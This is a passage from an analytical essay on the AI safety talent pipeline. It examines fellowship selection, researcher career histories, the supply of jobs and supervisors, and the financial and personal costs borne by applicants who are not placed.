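Ngo names Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, among the newcomers he respects, so Hobbhahn's career is a fair test of Ngo's view. In Hobbhahn's first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the risks of machines more capable than people. He then studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him start safety research in 2022 alongside his doctorate. He later put the doctorate on hold, joined MATS in early 2023, and decided that nobody was properly testing whether models could deceive the people training them.

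Hobbhahn says that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he had time to develop his plans and found his first colleagues. He also credits the grant, his mentor Evan Hubinger, and several people in the San Francisco Bay Area who urged him to try. The fellowship seems to have made a large difference to what he did, but it didn't bring him into the field, since he had already been preparing for seven years.

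He also did not need an oversized programme. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives the acceptance rate for the cohort before his as one in three, and as a doctoral student in machine learning who already had a safety grant, he would have been easy to spot. The book is the part of his story that most resembles broad recruitment, and it cost very little.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, could more easily have ended up outside AI safety. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about scientific thinking, and through it found LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He went to a summer camp for teenagers and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was rather weird and vague.

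An adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him during a call to gather information before deciding on a career, and put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but hadn't dared to approach. After graduating he nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but chose a year of three research internships instead. He now considers his research from the first nearly useless, and working remotely across an eight-hour time difference made the third harder. The internships still convinced him that AI safety was a realistic career. Anthropic then hired him, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah became his mentor.

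Nanda probably did need persuading, and he was persuaded by something close to what Ngo calls social proof. If he counts as exceptional, a recruiter following Ngo's rule would have missed him. Broad outreach first reached him through free writing and a student group, while one conversation and a few internships seem to have led him to choose AI safety over finance. A recruiter looking for undergraduates with offers from top trading firms might also have found him, though he might have been harder to convince without the years of reading beforehand.

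Personal encouragement is prominent in the other histories too. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says that students in Harvard's AI safety group kept reminding him to apply for things and made sure he didn't get lost along the way. One programme organiser who commented on the essay in Multiplier drew the same lesson and wondered how to offer more of this encouragement online. SPAR probably couldn't give it to 6,000 applicants.

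At least five of the nine people came through student groups at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. Recruiters at a few famous universities could have reached all five, so they are poor examples of the overlooked talent that a wide search is supposed to find. Kidd, a better example, was a physics doctoral student in Queensland until a workshop brought him to Berkeley, where he met many future colleagues. Bergal may have heard more stories from people close to her network, so successful recruits from less obvious places may be more common than her selection suggests.

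### Recruiting experienced people instead

A field could search less widely by recruiting people who have already done good work elsewhere. Emily Marais, who has written about moving into AI safety as a generalist, quotes the view that experienced people matter much more than junior ones, because they can lead competent organisations and bring others with them. The same passage describes most fellowships as internship programmes for AI companies.

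Experienced researchers should be easier to select. In the model of physicists' citations, ten papers indicate ability far better than one. Senior recruits could also supervise some of the junior people already waiting. But a record in one field only imperfectly predicts performance in another, and when established people move, they and the field they leave usually lose more.

According to Ngo, the AI safety community convinced several of the most influential AI researchers that the risk was real, but most of them still don't seem to think clearly about it. He finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind Safe Superintelligence, the company co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. This is only Ngo's judgement, but the skills needed to build AI may well differ from those needed to make it safe.

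Some experienced people are already trying to enter AI safety and finding it difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 new interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field. Those interviewed had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as technology, law and policy. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional skill, such as which events a candidate had attended.

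These interviewees mostly came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so their experiences may be worse than usual. Many also wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications. Employers had some reason to be cautious, because one organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. But if organisations are turning away good experienced people because they don't know the right vocabulary, changing how they hire would be cheaper than attracting another thousand students.

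Senior recruitment may still miss people who would start new lines of research. Ngo thinks young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers have absorbed existing ways of thinking and have more to lose. Another participant replied that established researchers founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation. The history is more mixed. John von Neumann was already a distinguished mathematician when he helped found game theory, but Alan Turing was young when he described his computing machines, and Ralph Merkle was a student when he helped invent public-key cryptography.

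### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A better test of whether programmes change careers would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in ability and commitment. If far more of the admitted group are doing good safety research five years later, the programme probably caused much of the difference. A small gap would suggest that it had little effect, because rejected applicants found other ways into the field.

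MATS's summer 2026 selection would suit this design because 63 applicants received no offer although at least one research group had ranked them. Suppose MATS compared them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, and found that 75% of those with offers and 55% of those without later worked in the field. The gap would be about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

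The same comparison would be almost useless for counting exceptional researchers. If one applicant in a hundred at this level is exceptional, each group would contain 0.6 of them on average. Even ten cohorts would yield about six in each group, too few to detect any difference that isn't huge.

Kidd has suggested following the participants of several programmes over time, and would bet that SPAR participants have much less research impact on average than MATS participants. But even with a low average, SPAR could succeed as a search for exceptional researchers if its larger intake included two who would not otherwise have come.

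Comparing applicants also can't test outreach, because all of them have already heard of the programme and chosen to apply. A funder could test outreach by listing 40 universities without an AI safety group, choosing 20 at random to receive money and an organiser, and counting how many students from each set became researchers. Job titles would not be enough for this count. Ngo objects to judging student groups by career placements because he thinks effective altruism may end up mainly supplying staff to Anthropic, which he considers mostly bad. Reviewers could instead read each person's best work after five years, without knowing which university it came from.

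## Whether the field can supervise and employ the people it attracts

The fourth premise of the search argument is that the field can supervise the people it attracts and then give them jobs or grants. Unless it does both, the field gains nothing from wide recruitment, even if that brings in exceptional researchers who would otherwise have stayed away.

### Why organisations avoid unproven newcomers

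The employers and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when money is plentiful, so organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision. They also said that a bad hire does serious damage, so organisations rely on references from colleagues they trust. A promising junior whom nobody in the field has worked with has no such reference, and can get one only by working under a supervisor.

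An example shows why an organisation might behave like this. Suppose a senior researcher does the work of seven ordinary researchers. A junior who does the work of one ordinary researcher, but takes up a day a week of the senior's time, adds 1 unit of work and reduces the senior's output by 1.4. An experienced recruit who does the same amount of work, but needs only half a day a month, reduces it by less than 0.2. The organisation will prefer the experienced recruit, even if the junior is more likely to become exceptional.

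The first and fourth premises are therefore in tension. The more unequal researchers' contributions are, the more a field gains by finding an exceptional researcher, but the more it loses when one spends a day supervising. Ordinary researchers could supervise instead, though they may be worse at recognising unusual ability.

If the number of supervisors stays the same, a larger pool of applicants leads to more rejections and no more trials. But supervisors aren't the only limit, since some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal rules on headcount. Fellowships also seem to have plenty of willing mentors. In the discussion below *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd says MATS accepted 100% of would-be mentors in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. Some of those it turned away may have been poor supervisors.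 Taking on a fellow for twelve weeks at a charity's expense is also much easier than managing an employee for years, so fellowships can probably grow faster than jobs. MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, which suggests that most mentors spend only a little of their time on mentoring.

The choice of mentors also affects which abilities a trial can reveal. One commenter on Kidd's essay complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment in favour of people with easier, less useful projects. If that is even partly true, adding more trial places of the current kind would find more people who are good at the easier projects.

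*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships, and at least a few governance ones, accept fewer people than they have room for. The evidence comes from research that was unpublished at the time, and the review doesn't say how many places stay empty. Programmes may leave places empty because the remaining applicants look too weak or because no mentor wants them. But if applications are a poor guide to ability, as the search argument assumes, a programme that has housing, staff and a willing mentor should usually take a chance on one more person. Programmes that reject thousands of people and still leave places empty are therefore not acting on that argument.

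### How many jobs are open to newcomers

Few advertised jobs are aimed at juniors. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations listed in their own hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, had a title such as intern or junior or asked for at most two years' experience, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 jobs stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. Anthropic's job board, which the snapshot treats separately because most jobs there aren't in safety, had nearly the same share of early-career openings.

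The 6% is a lower bound on the share of advertised jobs that a junior could get, because most of the remaining titles gave no sign of seniority. The sample is small, covers a single day, and excludes employers without a public feed. Organisations that hire fellows straight from their mentors may never advertise. Such hiring helps people who already hold a fellowship and makes things worse for everyone else.

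Any of these organisations would presumably make room for a researcher it knew to be exceptional. The shortage of junior jobs hinders the search mainly because a first job is the longest trial most people get, and the one in which they are most likely to show independence. Without one, a fellow who is only promising after twelve weeks may have nowhere to develop into an exceptional researcher.

The gap between applicants and jobs also seems to be widening. In a second version of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd writes that applications for MATS fellowships grow by 80% a year, while the number of people working in safety research grows by 25%. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher triples in three years. Kidd doesn't explain where the 25% comes from. If it is about right, the field can employ long-term roughly half of the people expected to complete research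 fellowships in 2026, since employing them all would take growth of about 50%. Experienced people from other fields would also take some of those jobs.

### What an 80% placement rate leaves out

MATS fellows have done much better than this. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety.

That figure excludes the people MATS rejected. If 80% of the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 end up in the field, MATS will have placed about 101 of its 2,203 applicants, or one in 22. Some of the other 2,077 applicants will find another way into the field and some will give up, but nobody publishes the share who get in.

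It is also poor evidence of how weaker programmes do. *Talent Constraints* expects MATS to place its fellows unusually well because of its prestige, and gives several reasons why short or remote programmes might do worse. A count of alumni from several programmes was also around 80%, but the person who compiled it gave reasons to doubt it.

Working in AI safety doesn't always mean having a job, either. MATS followed up 36 fellows whom it had selected twice, first for the programme and then for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6%, or about two people, were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research and 22% were in doctoral programmes. As of December 2024, 17% had not found employment. The job market has changed since then, and some of them probably found good posts later. Still, the share of fellows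 working on AI safety can stay high for a while even when organisations are hiring hardly anyone, because it includes independent researchers.

Asked in a 2025 survey how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but the other three mostly help a fellow beat other candidates to a job, which benefits the field only if the fellow is better than they are. The survey's employment figures aren't much use, because alumni chose whether to answer, and in five of the nine groups every respondent reported working at an AI safety organisation.

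### New organisations and new money

Defenders of a large pipeline can reply that good recruits create jobs. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem, according to MATS. If 100 fellows include ten founders who work in pairs, and each of their five organisations soon employs ten other people, there would be 50 jobs, enough for more than half of the remaining 90 fellows. If only one fellow in a hundred became a founder, as might happen in a less selective programme, there would be five jobs for the other 99 on the same assumptions.

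But new jobs in AI safety may not make AI safer. The critic who argued with Kidd about filtering also expected that most young people whom the field encourages to start something will end up selling training environments to AI companies, and thought this would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two companies from the AI safety field that sold training environments, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more such companies within two years.

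Funders and AI companies are also starting new programmes. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to take on problems nobody else is working on. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027.

Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the debut valuation, into a public benefit fund. Much of this money could go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health or animal welfare, and many employees can't sell or donate most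 of their shares until spring 2027.

This money may also be unreliable. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Redwood Research was running on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies going public. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that several of the field's other big funders are heavily invested in AI too. A commenter on a draft thought there was at least a 10% chance that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. After such a fall, organisations that had hired hundreds of juniors might have to let them go just as the field's other employers were cutting back.

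Reliable funding can pay for more fellowships within months, but unless organisations can hire senior researchers from AI companies or universities to supervise the fellows, they need years to train them. People also have to decide which projects to fund, and *Talent Constraints* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and that they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

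Funding therefore partly answers the objection. It raises the chance that the field can use an exceptional researcher once it finds one, and it can pay for more short trials. It does less for the many good but unexceptional juniors who need a manager for their first few years.

### What automation does to the search

AI is changing which people organisations want. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their working methods had "completely changed" in three years. They found that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than juniors do, because the senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed. Juniors often accept the bad code and build something that others have to rewrite. The organisations MATS interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good research judgement.

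These were forecasts, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 held up. The evidence since then partly supports them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. But the newest models were "borderline above" the bar for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so people's advantage in judgement may not last long either.

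Automation could make exceptional researchers more valuable, since one person with good judgement can now direct many AI agents, but it could also make researchers more equal. Suppose that output is judgement multiplied by execution, and that the two are independent and log-normal, with σ of 0.8 and 0.6. Output then has a σ of 1, and the top 1% of researchers produce 9% of the total. If AI then executes everyone's ideas equally well, only the differences in judgement remain. Everyone may produce more, but σ falls to 0.8 and the share of the top 1% falls to 6%.

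The top 1%'s share rises only if people with better judgement also get more out of AI. If this makes differences in judgement matter 50% more, σ becomes 1.2 and the top 1% produce 13% of the total. What MATS heard about senior engineers suggests something like this is happening, though seniority isn't the same as talent.

Time is a bigger problem for the search argument. Suppose that a gifted novice needs three years to learn to set a research agenda, and an experienced scientist from another field needs one. If human judgement in safety research stays valuable for ten years, the novice contributes for seven years and the scientist for nine, but if it stays valuable for only four, those figures fall to one and three. Novices may also take longer to learn than they used to, because they have usually developed judgement by running other people's experiments, and AI is taking over that work.

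AI may also shorten the training. A novice with AI agents can try ten ideas in the time one used to take, and can get help with code without interrupting a mentor. Someone who already chooses problems well might then show it within months, but only if they run their own projects early.

### Testing more people with the same supervisors

Some employers suggested four-week work trials to MATS as a way to cover four to five times as many candidates. Fitting three such trials into a twelve-week fellowship would only triple the number, so these employers presumably also expect to spend less time on each candidate.

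Whether this is an improvement depends on how much accuracy a shorter trial loses. Suppose the field has 20 posts to fill and can run either 100 long trials or 400 short ones, and that output is log-normal with σ = 1.

| Trials | Accuracy of each trial | Average output of the 20 people chosen (average candidate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 long | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 400 short | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 400 short | 0.4 | 2.1 |
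| 400 short | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The short trials do better than the long ones if their accuracy stays above about 0.42. That seems achievable for engineers, but less so for people who might set an agenda. The short trials would also leave 380 people without a post, compared with 80 for the long ones.

Employers want structured assessments from mentors, which would make the existing trials more useful. If every fellow left with one, an employer who had never met the fellow could use it instead of repeating the trial. Each assessment would take a mentor perhaps an hour. The employers MATS spoke to would trust an assessment only from a researcher whose standards they know, so fellows whose mentors they don't know would benefit less. Mentors also want their fellows to do well, and if they start praising everyone, their assessments will become as worthless as professors' letters.

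Programmes could also make better use of the candidates they reject. *Talent Constraints* suggests that people who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship might go straight to the interview stage at another, or be added to a shared database. This would help fill the empty places and cost far less than attracting new applicants.

The most direct way to increase supervision is to employ more research managers, who keep fellows' projects on track so that mentors can concentrate on the research. If managers halved the time a mentor spends on each fellow, the mentor could take on twice as many fellows. MATS already gives each fellow a dedicated research manager. But *Talent Constraints* finds that research managers are particularly hard to hire, even though they don't need to be great researchers. Managers who aren't great researchers may also be less able to tell whether a fellow's strange idea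 is brilliant or hopeless, so mentors would still have to do most of the judging.

MATS now runs a salaried residency for people who may be ready to set their own research agenda. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), residents pursue their own research for six to 24 months with help from advisers and earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year. This longer, more independent trial comes closer than a standard fellowship to testing for the exceptional research ability that the search is meant to find, but it takes at most 30 people a year, a tiny number compared with how many enter the pipeline.

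### The shortage of generalists

Several of these reforms depend on people whom a search for researchers isn't designed to find. The field is short of generalists, such as programme managers, heads of operations, grantmakers and people who can lead an organisation. *Talent Constraints* points out that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. If so, another head of operations could relieve the bottleneck more than another researcher, even a very good one.

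Generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but employers reject nearly all of them for lacking either experience or knowledge of the field. People usually gain that knowledge and prove their commitment through research fellowships, which select for research skill. Someone who would make an excellent manager but a mediocre researcher therefore struggles to get in. Many of the field's managers are researchers whose main strengths may lie elsewhere. Even student organisers, who get early practice at running things, mostly want to become researchers.

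Programmes have begun to respond. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is offering summer 2027 fellowships in London for people in communications, policy, operations and programme management. Both remain small compared with the research fellowships.

The field may also be looking in the wrong places. *Talent Constraints* says that outside AI safety, there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders except effective altruism organisers. One reader found this astounding, because environmental, labour and public-health movements have employed such people for decades. The author had earlier told another commenter that people with this background exist but are hard to find. Such people would still need to learn about AI safety, but if the reader is right, the field could recruit many of the managers it lacks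 without first putting thousands of people through a search for researchers.

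## What unplaced entrants lose and gain

The field can supervise and employ only some of the people it attracts in its search for exceptional researchers. The rest lose time or income, ranging from a week or two spent on applications to most of a year's income for someone who leaves a job to prepare.

### The cost of applying

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one applicant's log of the hours spent applying to seven programmes. MATS took 22 hours, Constellation's Astra fellowship took 17.5, and the other five took between 3 and 9 each. The total was about 60 hours, counting a coding test shared by MATS and Astra only once. At a salary of $80,000 a year, that time was worth about $2,300. The applicant did well, receiving three offers.

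Official estimates can make applying look quicker than it is. *Applying to MATS* estimates that the general application takes one to two hours, but applicants who advance then face tests, work samples and interviews. One person who got a place for autumn 2026 spent 35 to 40 hours applying, mostly on written answers for nine research groups, eight of which rejected them.

Multiplying such figures by the number of applicants gives a rough estimate of the total hours spent on a selection round. The head counts below are from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* and cover summer 2026. The hours are assumptions based on the two applicants' experience.

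| Stage | People | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General application | 2,203 | 2 | 4,406 |
| Tests and written answers for research groups | 1,991 | 15 | 29,865 |
| Work test or interview | 519 | 5 | 2,595 |
| All stages | | | 36,866 |

This comes to 17 hours per applicant and 290 per offer. The 126 people with offers would work about 60,000 hours in a twelve-week fellowship at 40 hours a week. Applicants would therefore spend more than half as many hours applying, in total, as the fellows would spend on research.

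The weakest assumption is the 15 hours in the middle row, which would be right only if everyone who passed the first screen applied carefully and completed the next stage. Halving that figure reduces the total to about 22,000 hours, and people who let a language model write their answers spend even less time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* makes a similar allowance for low-effort job applications. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and people who don't get the job spend all but four of those hours. Even if 90% of the applicants made hardly any effort, the others would have spent 200 hours.

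Programmes can reduce this burden by asking for less at the start. ERA, another fellowship in the log, used a two-hour form, a half-hour recorded interview and a one-hour live interview, and requested references only from people who passed the first round. If MATS had required tests and written answers only from the 804 people whose applications reached research groups for review, the total in the table would have fallen by nearly half. But MATS would have had to choose those 804 using a short form, and would probably have chosen less well.

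### The cost of preparing

Committed entrants lose much more. *An AI Safety Career Switch Postmortem* describes how its author, a philosophy graduate, left software development for AI policy and took a master's degree in Canada, mostly on scholarships. The author wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises, sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research, and completed a government placement. The author then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report, but got no interviews, even though researchers and officials had kept saying that the author sounded "super-qualified". The author gave up a year after the placement ended.

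This can be especially hard on experienced people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* covers 18 professionals, of whom at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven no longer felt able to continue.

The next table is a budget for one imaginary entrant who leaves a job, studies, applies widely and then returns to their old occupation. All figures are assumed and are before tax.

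| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | Nine months away from an $80,000 job | $60,000 |
| Courses, travel and conferences | A few events and some paid tuition | $2,000 |
| Delayed career | Pay 3% lower on return, with the gap closing evenly over ten years | $12,000 |
| Grants and part-time work | Income during the nine months | −$10,000 |
| Net cost | | $64,000 |

This is more than 25 times the cost of the 60 hours of applications. The figure would be far lower for a student who prepares during a summer holiday, and higher for a senior engineer. It excludes the cost of discouragement, which comes up in nearly every first-hand account.

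### Who should prevent the waste

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compares unplaced entrants to bycatch, fish caught in nets meant for other species. Its typical case is someone who writes blog posts, applies for jobs and seeks grants without success, until even reading about the subject reminds them of failure. It advises them to start with small, concrete projects, aim for twenty years of steady growth, and support each other. It also says that organisations can't be responsible for meeting all their needs.

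One commenter replied that the people recruiting newcomers should fix the problem, and wanted a network of mentors who could tell newcomers which projects were worth doing and which jobs were likely to end in disappointment. Another went through the essay's advice point by point and found that much of it, such as trying things and taking time to work out a direction, was what had left people stranded. Slow growth also makes little sense to someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years.

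The commenters who blame organisations have the better case, at least on information. An individual can limit the damage by keeping a job, but only the people running a programme know how an applicant compared with the others. Newcomers also can't see how many people before them gave up.

More recent accounts suggest that people's ability to keep trying depends on money. *Stop applying and get to work* is a first-person account of spending about seven months of 2025 mainly on applications, becoming discouraged, and offering free help to existing projects instead. It recommends this only to people with a sufficient financial safety net. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes six months of treating paid web-design work as a side project while redesigning websites for two organisations without pay. She had also heard "whispers of exploitation"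 from others trying to enter the field. One reader wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty, and said that a mentor of hers was leaving because of family obligations and the need for an income.

People make similar complaints about effective altruist organisations in general. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball reports applying for about 25 jobs in the first half of 2025, each of which drew hundreds of candidates, and one of which drew more than 1,200.

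These people chose to write or talk about their experience. Someone who found a job in a month, or returned to an old one, has less reason to do so. Their accounts are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not a reliable guide to how common those problems are.

### What long training costs scientists

Biomedical science has had a surplus of junior researchers for decades, and economists have measured what those researchers lose. Most people with a new biomedical doctorate take a postdoc, a temporary and poorly paid research post under an established scientist, and many hope it will lead to a permanent academic job. Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, studied 10,402 people who earned their doctorates in the United States between 1980 and 2010. About 80% began with a postdoc, and this group spent an average of 4.5 of their first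 eight years as postdocs. Ten years after the doctorate, 27% of the former postdocs who were working had a tenured or tenure-track research job. The figure was 21% for the most recent graduates in the data.

Former postdocs who ended up in industry earned 21% less over their first 15 years than people who had gone straight into work, a loss of about $240,000. The loss was 17% in government and non-profit jobs and in academic research off the tenure track. The former postdocs' salaries eventually caught up but didn't clearly overtake the others, so employers seem to have paid little extra for the training.

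These are correlations, and people who take postdocs may differ from those who don't, for example by caring less about pay. But Kahn and Ginther found that people with stronger academic records were more likely to take a postdoc, which suggests that differences in ability don't explain the loss.

*What's another year?* (Cheng, 2023), a larger study of 135,599 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, had similar results for earnings but more favourable ones for what people get in return. Each year as a postdoc was associated with average annual earnings $3,730 lower over thirty years, or about $112,000 in total. However, among people who moved into tenure-track jobs, 51% of postdocs did so at one of the most research-intensive universities, compared with 30% of those who came straight from graduate school. Some postdocs probably knowingly give up money for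 the chance to do more research.

The system persists partly because it suits the people who run it. *Competition and Careers in Biosciences* (Freeman, Weinstein and colleagues, 2001) describes research as a tournament in which heads of laboratories compete, using students and postdocs as cheap labour. A laboratory head may recognise that trainees are struggling and would do better to leave sooner, but still has good reason to rely on trainees as long as cheap ones are available.

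People admitted to AI safety fellowships fare much better than the postdocs did. MATS lasts twelve weeks and pays at a rate of about $77,000 a year, well above what the postdocs earned even after inflation. The postdocs' situation is closer to that of people who move between unpaid courses, volunteering and short projects for several years without a lasting job. If employers outside the field don't value that experience, these people may be worse off than postdocs, who at least receive a salary while they wait.

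### What narrow rejection does to a career

Losing a competition sometimes seems to make people better. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and the two groups had looked alike beforehand. Narrowly missing a grant added about 12.6 percentage points to the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

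Part of the difference could come from survivorship, the effect of counting only those who remain, rather than from rejection strengthening people. Suppose each group contains 90 scientists who write hits 15% of the time and ten who never do, and everyone writes equally many papers. If rejection drives out those ten, the survivors' hit rate is 15%, against 13.5% for the group that won grants, even though rejection improved nobody.

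Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest hits and the most publications, which raised the winning group's hit rate as far as possible. The rejected scientists still did better, so some of them probably improved, perhaps because they worked harder or learned from the failure.

By a rough count, the rejected group as a whole also produced at least as many hits as the winners. It had about 11% fewer active scientists, but those who remained published as many papers each and had a 21% higher hit rate. A setback can therefore end some people's careers in a field without leaving the field worse off. Judging an oversized pipeline only by what the survivors achieve leaves out the losses of the people who left.

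The result gives very little reassurance to most people rejected by AI safety fellowships. The scientists in the study had finished years of training and were ready to lead their own research. They had also narrowly missed out, whereas research groups ranked only 3% of the MATS applicants who received no offer in summer 2026. And the scientists had ten years to recover, which an AI safety researcher may not have if AI soon automates the work.

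### What entrants gain

Preparation isn't wasted if it's useful elsewhere. The hypothetical entrant who lost $64,000 would get it back if the new skills raised their pay by 8% for ten years. That seems plausible for a programmer who learns to train and test AI models, since many companies pay for that skill, but less so for someone who mainly learned the field's vocabulary and debates. *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* describes unsuccessful applicants as unemployed with "very weird niche skills and knowledge that we can’t use elsewhere".

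Some people also value the search for its own sake. In *How I made my career choices*, a researcher who now works on alignment at Arcadia Impact calls about a year and a half of trying out different kinds of work bumpy but "super valuable". One would expect that from somebody who got a job, so the philosopher who left software is better evidence, having failed and still not expecting to regret the attempt. The master's degree brought back the experience of being good at something. The philosopher also accepts the logic of the search argument, writing that "it makes sense that a lot of people need to try and fail."

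Others create their own work. Five of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had focused on independent projects after months of applications, and some people in the study had registered organisations or started consultancies. It is unclear whether these ventures will support them or do much for AI safety.

Adults are entitled to accept long odds. People write novels and found companies knowing they will probably fail, and it would be patronising to stop them. Someone who has savings, understands the chances and cares about AI risk may reasonably spend a year trying to enter AI safety research.

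### When the invitation is fair

Under the search argument, a programme has reason to invite another person into AI safety even if that person can expect to lose by joining, because the field gains from the small chance that the newcomer is exceptional. This differs from an ordinary risky career such as writing novels, where people who fail were mostly pursuing their own success.

This conflict is smaller than it looks, because most entrants want AI to go well and benefit if someone else makes it safer. But they can accept a sacrifice for that reason only if they know they are being asked to make one. A candid invitation would say that most people who prepare won't find a job, and that the field wants them to try anyway because it can't tell in advance who will be exceptional. Doctors who run drug trials have a similar duty. Patients often assume that a trial exists to treat them, and the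 doctors are supposed to explain that its main purpose is to learn something for future patients.

Public appeals for talent tend to be vaguer. One reader of Marais's essay thought people should stop saying AI safety is short of generalists, because if demand were so high, nobody would have to do months of unpaid work to get a job. Ball warned that repeated calls to consider an impactful career could start to look like a pyramid scheme. There can be a real shortage of senior or highly skilled people even when most applicants have little chance. An appeal that leaves this out misleads the people it is most likely to hurt.

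The chance of success matters a great deal when preparation is expensive. If someone spends $64,000 on the attempt and learns nothing that is useful in other work, a career in AI safety would have to be worth $128,000 more than the alternative to justify the expense at a 50% chance of success, and $640,000 more at a 10% chance.

Programmes have an incentive to encourage everybody to apply, because an extra application takes little work to review, especially if a language model reads it first, and may come from the researcher they are looking for. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* shows how this incentive can influence even helpful advice. In it, Pivotal offers a calculator that multiplies the chance of admission by the fellowship's value to the applicant, then subtracts the cost of applying. An undergraduate with a 2% chance comes out about £180 ahead, but most of that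 depends on valuing intangible benefits, such as contacts and doing good, at £8,000. Pivotal tells readers to trust their gut and apply if a negative answer feels wrong, but to trust the numbers and apply if the answer is positive and they feel unsure.

To its credit, Pivotal publishes its acceptance rate and gives an example of someone who shouldn't apply, and its application takes only two to four hours. But the calculation of whether it's worth applying holds only for an individual. If another thousand people apply for the same number of places, applicants as a group win no more places and spend perhaps 3,000 more hours. Any gain comes from better selection and goes to the programme and the field.

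Discouraging people also has downsides. Ball suggested, half in jest, telling people to save themselves the trouble if they aren't confident of their fit. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that some people, especially women and people from ethnic minorities, are more likely to rule themselves out of jobs they would do well. The best answer is probably for programmes to encourage doubtful students to spend two hours on an application form, but advise them not to leave university or a job until a supervised trial has gone well.

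Paying entrants for some of their work is practical. If MATS paid all 519 people who reached a work test or interview $40 an hour for five hours, it would cost about $104,000, roughly 5% of the cost of twelve weeks of stipends for the 126 people with offers. Organisations that rely on volunteers could instead offer short paid contracts, as another reader of Marais's essay suggested, which would also show them how well someone works. Paying everyone who prepares independently is harder, because almost anyone could claim to be preparing and the money would attract more entrants. People who prepare independently lose the most and are the hardest to compensate, so honest information is more important for them.

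### Acceptance rates, rejection letters and referrals

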